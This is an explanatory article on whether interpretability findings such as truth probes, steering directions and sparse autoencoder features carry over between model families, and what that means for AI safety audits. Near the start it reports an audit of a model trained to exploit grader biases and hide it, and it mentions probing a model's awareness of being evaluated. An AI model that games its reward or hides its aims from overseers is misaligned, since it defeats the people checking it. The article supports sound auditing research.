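# Can Interpretability Findings Transfer Between Model Families to Cut Audit Costs?

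## What would an auditor reuse from one model to another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers have found internal signals that track whether a sentence is true, components that copy patterns from earlier in a text, and directions that push a chatbot toward or away from refusing a request. They usually make such a finding in one model, most often an open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that define it) anyone can download. The finding may not hold in other models, such as the developer's next release, a model from another family, or a closed model, whose weights only its developer holds. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

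Auditors have the most to gain from an answer. They examine a model's safety properties and must justify their conclusions to others. Black-box access lets them see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them read and change its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists white-box access as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability.

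Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such audit. Anthropic trained a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to seek high scores from the AI graders used in training, to exploit invented biases in those graders, and to hide that it was doing so. One invented bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The best-performing team searched the model's internal features, and one researcher needed 90 minutes to find the training documents behind the behavior. Searching the training data by meaning found the same documents just as well, which weakens the case for the internal tools. But when the researchers started with only a suspicious omelette recipe, text search returned more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote included some about grader bias. The researchers switched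 those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Auditors must repeat this kind of work because models keep changing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they call for new reviews when a developer releases a new model. Developers already investigate internals release by release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, has a long section on probing and suppressing that model's internal representations of being under evaluation. Most of the tools in such an investigation are built for one set of weights. If some of them also worked on the next model, the auditor would not have to start from scratch.

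### A running example: reading truth from activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of simple units, called neurons, that transforms the information at each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers these parts compute for a given input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

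Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things; one neuron in an image model fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or output that the model represents internally. They often find features as directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find many such directions at once. It is trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features.

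Truth is a well-studied case. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed models from the LLaMA-2 family simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of the work being to make sure that each was plainly true or plainly false. They recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark, averaged it over the true statements (μ⁺) and over the false ones (μ⁻), and subtracted:

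θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ is a candidate truth direction. A probe is a simple classifier, which here scores a new statement with centered activations x as p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly labeled Spanish-to-English translations more than 95% of the time in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Word patterns do not explain this result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone, and it scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes reached 0.97.

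Localization means finding the layer or component where a feature sits. Marks and Tegmark did this by patching. They ran the model on a prompt asking whether Chicago is in Canada, then again with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The activations that mattered were those over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and just before the answer. The researchers placed the probe over the end of the statement, at layer 15 in the 13B model.

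An auditor can also use a direction to steer a model, adding it to the activations or subtracting it to change behavior. Marks and Tegmark added a direction, θ, to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved from false toward true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full conversion. In the 13B model, θ scored 0.85 when trained on city statements and their negations. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, scored 0.33, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. Naseem (2026) concludes more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

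None of this explains how the model works out that Chicago is not in Canada. Explaining that requires finding a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. A description of a truth circuit would identify which attention heads combine information about the city and the country, which neurons supply the geography, and how the true-or-false result reaches the output.

### Five things to reuse

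Suppose an auditor has all of this for LLaMA-2-13B, the source model, and must examine a different one, the target model. "Reusing the finding" could mean any of five things, listed from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What the auditor reuses | In the truth example | Evidence needed in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis | Models may represent truth as a direction | A new search finds such a signal, and wording alone does not account for it |
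| A method | Average true and false activations, then subtract | The same recipe, run on the target's own activations, gives a probe that works on new kinds of statement |
| A location | Look at the closing punctuation, around the middle layers | A sweep over the target's layers and positions picks out the same place |
| A working tool | The vector θ itself | θ classifies and steers almost as well as a direction built in the target, and far better than a random one |
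| An explanation | An account of which components compute truth, and how | Interventions on the matching components change behavior as the account predicts |

An auditor can reuse a hypothesis from another model with little effort, and if it is wrong, the auditor has wasted a search. Reusing a method requires more care, because it can run without error on the new model but find something other than what the auditor was looking for. Marks and Tegmark applied the same method to three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface details such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The two kinds of statement shared a direction only in the 70B model.

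The best layer for a truth probe seems more stable across models, but it also depends on the question. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes peak in the middle layers of every model it tested. Researchers compare models of different depth by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both count as 0.5. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models and found no single best one, because simple facts became readable in early layers and arithmetic much later. They scored probes by AUROC, on which 1 means that every true statement ranks above every false one, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements ("The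 city of Paris is not in Australia"), the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, ranking false statements above true ones. An auditor who reused layer 8 and checked it only on sentences without "not" would see an excellent score and miss this reversal.

A matching layer is not enough to make a tool work in another model. θ is a list of numbers in the source model's coordinates, and another model may use different coordinates or a stream of a different width. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of very small transformers, concludes that two training runs learn the same features only up to a rotation, so their directions match only after the right rotation is applied. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that SAE dictionaries have the same problem, because nothing links an entry in one model's dictionary to an entry in another's. To move a tool, researchers fit a map, usually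 a linear function that turns source activations into target activations for the same inputs. They then compare the carried tool with a native tool, one built from scratch in the target. Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces. A specificity control checks whether a random or unrelated direction of equal size would have done as much.

Even a tool that transfers perfectly to a new model keeps its weaknesses. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth generalize to the other four but do poorly on sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear. That failure would carry over to the new model, which is a serious problem for a safety audit.

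The fact that a tool works also doesn't establish why it works. Marks and Tegmark built one of their directions from text unrelated to truth, using only whether the last word was probable. The direction was a poor truth probe, and did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet when used to steer the 13B model, it scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true, probably because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translation statements used for that test. An auditor who saw only the steering result could easily have mistaken the direction for a truth mechanism.

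### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims in *Zoom In* about networks that classify images: features are their basic units, features connect to form circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The last claim became known as the universality hypothesis. The evidence for it, which *Zoom In* itself called anecdotal, was that a handful of low-level features, such as curve detectors, appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. If the strongest form of universality held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If universality mostly failed, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing.

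Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two versions of universality. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the single reordering of five objects that has the same effect as two reorderings in sequence. The networks consistently learned one algorithm. They turned the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplied them to get ρ(ab), and gave the highest score to the answer c that matched. But a group has several basic families of such matrices, and which families a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the random seed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda consider this compelling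 evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The result also doesn't fit the ranking in the table, because an auditor could reuse the outline of the explanation, but a detector built for one network's matrices might find nothing in the next network.

Whether networks appear to learn the same solution depends partly on the level at which they are described. Other work from 2023 had reported that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learn entirely different circuits from the same data. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that these networks have equivalent geometry and argued that universality may hold. In language models, Barez and colleagues see support for the weak form of universality in recurring attention patterns, features and circuits. They find less support for the strong form, where the evidence comes mainly from similarity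 measures that recent studies have shown to be fragile.

Labels such as "weak universality" can mislead because their meaning varies between papers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) used the open Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to check Anthropic's published claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. It justified the swap by "weak" universality, meaning that models with similar tasks, data and architectures learn similar features. Chughtai and colleagues use the term to mean that models share underlying principles but the features they learn depend partly on chance, which is too weak a claim to support the swap.

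### The gaps between models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) divides the hypothesis into four questions. The first is whether models with different training settings converge on similar structures. The second is whether the features and circuits of small models reappear in larger ones. The third is how similar the mechanisms of different architectures are, and the fourth concerns different languages and kinds of data. In practice, an auditor encounters these differences in five forms.

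- **Another random seed:** the same design and data, with different starting weights and a different order of training examples.
- **A fine-tuned version:** the same weights after further training.
- **Another size:** a different number of layers, and usually a stream of a different width.
- **Another family:** a different developer's data and recipe, often with differences in size and design as well.
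- **Another architecture:** different parts altogether. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no attention heads, so an explanation phrased in terms of heads cannot even be stated for it.

A raw tool such as θ transfers most easily to a fine-tuned version of the source model, more easily than to another seed, because the fine-tuned version inherits the source model's coordinates. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe on Qwen3-32B, froze it, and applied it to 15 fine-tuned versions of that model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. However, at a threshold allowing 1% false positives, the probe typically caught only half of the cases it should have. The paper reports no degradation from fine-tuning, so the low catch rate seems to come from the probe itself rather than the transfer.

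For each SAE feature in Pythia-160M, a small transformer, Wang and colleagues searched a comparison model for the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.681 with Mamba-130M, 0.725 with a Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.806 with the same Pythia when only the SAE was retrained. Retraining the SAE therefore accounts for more than half of Mamba's shortfall from a perfect 1. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. But Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer, and models from rival developers seldom share either.

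## Do independently trained models represent information in similar ways?

Rival developers use different data, tokenizers and designs, but their models all learn from records of the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this pushes models toward the same internal representation, a statistical model of reality, as they grow and train on more data and tasks. If a strong form of this hypothesis held, an auditor would have a reason to expect a finding from Llama to hold even in a closed model.

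### The argument for convergence

Researchers compare models by how each one relates inputs to one another, because the models' activation vectors differ in coordinates and number of dimensions. If f(x) is a model's activation vector for input x, the dot product f(x)·f(y) measures how similarly the model represents x and y. A kernel is the table of these products for all pairs of inputs, and the more similar two models' kernels are, the more the models agree. Huh and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, which finds each input's nearest neighbors in both models and counts how many are the same.

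Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. The paper also compared language models with vision models using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. The best match scored only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

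"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well enough for all of them. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which reduces the options further.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for a simplified world. This world is a series of separate events, and each kind of data, such as images or text, records every event in its own one-to-one code. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such model gives observations a and b the dot product

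f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. A one-to-one code does not change how often events occur together, so a model of images and a model of text end up with the same dot products. Their vectors can still differ by a rotation, which leaves dot products unchanged, so even in this ideal world a truth direction could not move between them without a map.

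Real data break the proof's assumptions. A photograph cannot easily express a belief in free speech, and a sentence leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information cannot fully converge, and limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks. This limit matters for audits because a hidden objective can come from a model's own training rather than from facts about the world. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect the objective that Anthropic trained into Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a match in another developer's model.

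### Centered kernel alignment

The most common measure of similarity between representations is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Run the same inputs through both models and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per activation number. Subtract each column's mean. The usual, linear version of CKA is then

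CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when numbers in one model rise and fall with numbers in the other. The result is the same as the cosine between the two models' kernels. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the kernels match up to a constant factor.

CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, so the score is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's or are all twice as large. Stretching the activations along only some axes can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change cannot distinguish between representations at least as wide as the number of inputs, and streams are often that wide.

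CKA also summarizes the whole representation. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that it does not identify which features two models share.

### Similar inputs, different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. They tested 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began to answer.

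Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Before this decision layer, the average similarity between models (CKA) was 0.875. After it, the average was 0.274, and CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over to other architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. They inferred this from similarity scores and did not transfer any circuits between models. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

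The models' representations were also more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least 10 solved. Nearest-neighbor overlap showed the same pattern, as did CKA between the two largest models (0.901 and 0.839). If models converged because they accurately represented the same reality, similarity should have been higher on the problems they solved.

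Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, while a science question can be answered in several ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and have not tested it. For the other subjects, they suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a problem the model cannot solve, which makes different models' activations more alike. Their evidence is a moderate correlation in six models.

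Their last experiment comes closest to what an auditor would do. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. That is a gain of about 3 percentage points, although the probe beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs. They do not explain in the methods section how they applied a probe to a stream of a different width.

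Usama and Chang then removed from the activations the information that the probe used, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That test relied on only 5 of the 800 problems, the ones that every model had solved. With problems that at least 10 models had solved, the figure rose to 5.5%. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. The result is weaker evidence about other shared information, because a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right may be a by-product of producing the answer. Removing it would then change little even if the models solved the problem in the same way.

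### What untrained models do to the evidence

Usama and Chang also compared untrained models with random weights. Pairs of these models had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for pairs of trained ones. A score near 0.86 therefore cannot show, by itself, that two models have learned the same things. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the transformer design, and think that training makes models' representations less similar.

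Other researchers have found the opposite. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that seven trained language models were more alike than untrained copies of the same designs. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports 30 to 100 times more alignment in trained encoders than in randomly initialized ones. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, got both results from a single pair of models, depending on the measure.

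| Study | Models | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | 14 language models | Standard CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | 14 language models | Shared neighbors | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 language models | Debiased CKA | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 | Standard CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 | Shared neighbors | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

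Part of the disagreement comes from a flaw in the standard CKA formula. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, and got a CKA of 0.976. In so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each sample resembles only itself. Both kernels therefore match simply because they have large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. A corrected formula, debiased CKA, gave 0.001 for the same data.

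Usama and Chang used the standard formula with 800 problems, which is fewer than the count of numbers in any of their models' streams, so their scores are probably too high. But this flaw cannot explain all of the similarity, because their untrained models also shared more neighbors than their trained ones, and chance produces very little overlap on that measure. Even with the corrected formula, Tang and colleagues found a score of 0.46 between untrained models. Some similarity evidently comes from running the same text through similar designs. Training can increase or reduce that similarity, depending on the measure and the inputs, so any similarity score needs an untrained baseline computed the same way.

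Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) applied a different baseline to the original hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled one model's inputs so that the rows of the two tables no longer matched, computed the similarity, and repeated this 200 times. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. Their calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

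with negative values set to 0. It corrects for wide streams, and also for the common practice of comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match, which favors deep models.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between language and vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. Shuffling does not settle the question about untrained models, though, because two untrained models given the same text can also score above a shuffled baseline.

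### Agreement up to a rotation

The strongest recent evidence for shared geometry comes from an experiment that changed models' behavior. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked what each direction inside a model does to its output. A Jacobian is a table that records how a small change in each number at one layer changes each number at the last layer. They averaged this table over many texts to get J. If u is the list of weights that the model uses to score a word at the output, then

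v = Jᵀu

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The vectors v for all words make up what they call the model's J-space.

One study compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words, using debiased CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are. Between families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of the similarity was present in the output weights, which scored 0.64 by themselves. Keeping those weights but randomizing the layers before them gave a score of 0.57, so the trained layers added the remaining 0.21 of the 0.78.

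Murphy and Brostow's high scores in late layers need not contradict the drop that Usama and Chang found, because the two studies measured different things. Murphy and Brostow averaged each word's effect over many texts, while Usama and Chang recorded one activation for each reasoning problem. Models could have similarly arranged directions for words and still use those directions differently to solve a problem.

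The researchers then tested whether a rotation could transfer word directions from one model to another. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for 56 source-target pairs from different families. Adding a transferred direction to the target model raised the intended word's probability about as much as adding the target's own direction did. They also compared the side effects on other words, since pushing a model toward "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of the transferred and native directions had a correlation of 0.72, which is 92% of the 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation fitted on mismatched words failed to transfer the directions.

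The method also worked between text and images. An "elephant" minus "dog" direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, made the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. The effect was much weaker in image classifiers trained without text, where it was 23% as large as the effect of the classifier's own direction.

Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation is enough. The language models they studied rescale the stream before each layer reads it, in a step called normalization. Without this step, someone could stretch the stream along one axis and undo the stretch in the next layer's weights without changing the output, so the angles between directions would be arbitrary. Normalization prevents the next layer from undoing an uneven stretch, which makes the angles a real property of the model. This does not explain why two separately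 trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains that similarity.

Single words are an easy case, and auditors are more likely to care about tendencies such as flattery or deception. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took directions for seven character traits from four instruction-tuned models and transferred them between families using a rotation fitted only on words. The transferred directions shifted every trait they could test in the intended way, with an average recovery of 0.57 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). This recovery is well above zero, but a transferred direction would still be a noticeably weaker tool for an auditor.

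### Why a similarity score cannot replace a test

A tool can be reused across two models even when their CKA is low. Suppose model A represents each statement with two numbers. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is +1 if it is about a city and −1 if it is not. Model B has the same two numbers and a third, which is +10 for long statements and −10 for short ones. On a balanced set of statements, the CKA between A and B is 0.014, but a probe that reads only the first number identifies true statements perfectly in both models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequal scaling and redundant features can lower CKA even when two representations align exactly.

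A high CKA is not sufficient either. Suppose model C represents length as +10 or −10 and truth as +1 or −1, while model D represents only length. Their CKA is above 0.999 because length accounts for nearly all the variation, but a truth probe cannot work on D, which does not represent truth. Safety-relevant features may well account for similarly little of the variation. Real models' representations do contain a few numbers that are much larger than the rest, and Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the near-zero CKA between his trained models to them.

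He also found that a good match between activations does not guarantee an effect on behavior. He trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated activation was closer to the correct activation than to 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. He then inserted translated activations into the target model as it wrote and checked whether its text moved toward the original question. With Phi-3-mini as the target, this happened in 23.3% of trials, and never with an activation from the wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the target, the text never moved toward the original question, although the activations had matched just as well. With only 30 trials per pair, the experiment is too small to show how common such failures are.

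A similarity score can also mislead an auditor about which source model to use. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a debiased CKA of 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a larger model with separately trained weights, and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. A raw direction is much more likely to work in the instruction-tuned version, but an auditor who went by CKA would choose Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

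## Which features recur across models, and which do not?

To find out which features two models share, researchers first need a list of features from each model, which they usually get by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model produce lists that differ in many features. Before comparing models this way, researchers need to know how much of the difference comes from the SAEs.

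### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be a model's activations at one layer for one token. An SAE turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and b. The function σ leaves most strengths at zero and makes the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the second equation adds up a few directions in different amounts: ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec. In the original design, training minimizes

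‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term penalizes a poor copy of h and the second penalizes using many features. A newer type, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activation. Features don't come with labels, so researchers read the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, or have a language model describe them, and then check whether the description predicts where the feature fires in new text.

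To match features between two SAEs for the same model, researchers compare decoder directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Comparing directions this way isn't meaningful between models with different coordinates, so researchers instead run the same text through both models, record how strongly each feature fires on each token, and pair the features whose firing correlates best.

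### Two SAEs for the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

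Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well (0.865 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second SAE might never have learned that the model represents these country names.

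Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found much more agreement in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Of all features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

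The gap between 30% and 75% comes partly from the counting rule, so neither percentage describes language models in general. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a feature "paired" if its decoder direction is close enough to one in the other SAE, and "shared" only if the encoder directions also agree. Gerasimov and colleagues used something like the looser rule. Their dictionary was also an eighth the size of the Llama dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

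Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable features matter. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the SAE's copy of the activations and to the model's next-word predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features, so most unstable features seem to represent minor details of spelling and punctuation. But the removal test measures average damage over ordinary text, so it would also show little damage from removing a feature for a rare unsafe behavior.

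### Why a match can fail when the model has not changed

Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional region of its activation space for a group of related properties. One SAE might cover the region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. These are also at right angles and span the same region, but the highest cosine between any direction in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, so none of the directions would match at a threshold of 0.7.

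Gerasimov and colleagues built a larger version of this case. They generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. GPT-2 shows signs of the same problem. Its unstable features occupy fewer effective dimensions than its stable ones (59–65% of those available, against 80–81%), and the main axes of one SAE's unstable features describe another SAE's unstable features well. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises in this way.

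Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On the same GPT-2 layer, 81% of the features in SAEs of the original design were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But these SAEs reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs, so an auditor choosing between the two designs has to trade repeatability against completeness.

The amount of training data also affects whether SAE features recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even after 10 billion tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues still found that about 8% of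 features were unstable.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two such SAEs must end up with the same features as the data grow if they share a training objective, training comes close to the best solution, and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Features that share a plane can break the last condition, because several dictionaries may then fit equally well.

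A feature can have a readable description without being real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic descriptions could still score highly, but the stable features largely disappeared. An auditor who wants to reuse a feature therefore has good reason to check first that it reappears with another seed.

### Matched directions can act differently

Even features with matching decoder directions can behave differently, because a decoder direction shows what a feature adds but not when it fires. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the activations, separately removed the matching feature found by an SAE trained with another seed, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference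 between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

At the layer where the features sit, the same error has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the two firing patterns agree, and r is the overall strength of the second feature relative to the first. Li found that a cutoff of 0.25 on this error predicted the result at the output and was wrong in at most 1.3% of cases. By this measure, the usual threshold is lenient. At c = 0.7, the error is 0.51, about twice the cutoff, even with identical firing patterns and the most favorable r. These results come from image models, but the formula applies to any SAE with decoder directions of length 1.

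### From neurons to features across models

Before SAEs became common, researchers looked for matching neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

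excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The few neurons that recurred were mostly easy to interpret. Some fired on a particular letter, covering 18 of the 26 letters, and others fired after a comma or in medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal later in training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

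SAE features recur much more often than neurons do. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M and found that over 55% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Fewer than 15% of neurons reached 0.4. For over 60% of the features, the best match in Mamba was about as good (within 0.05) as the best match in a second Pythia model.

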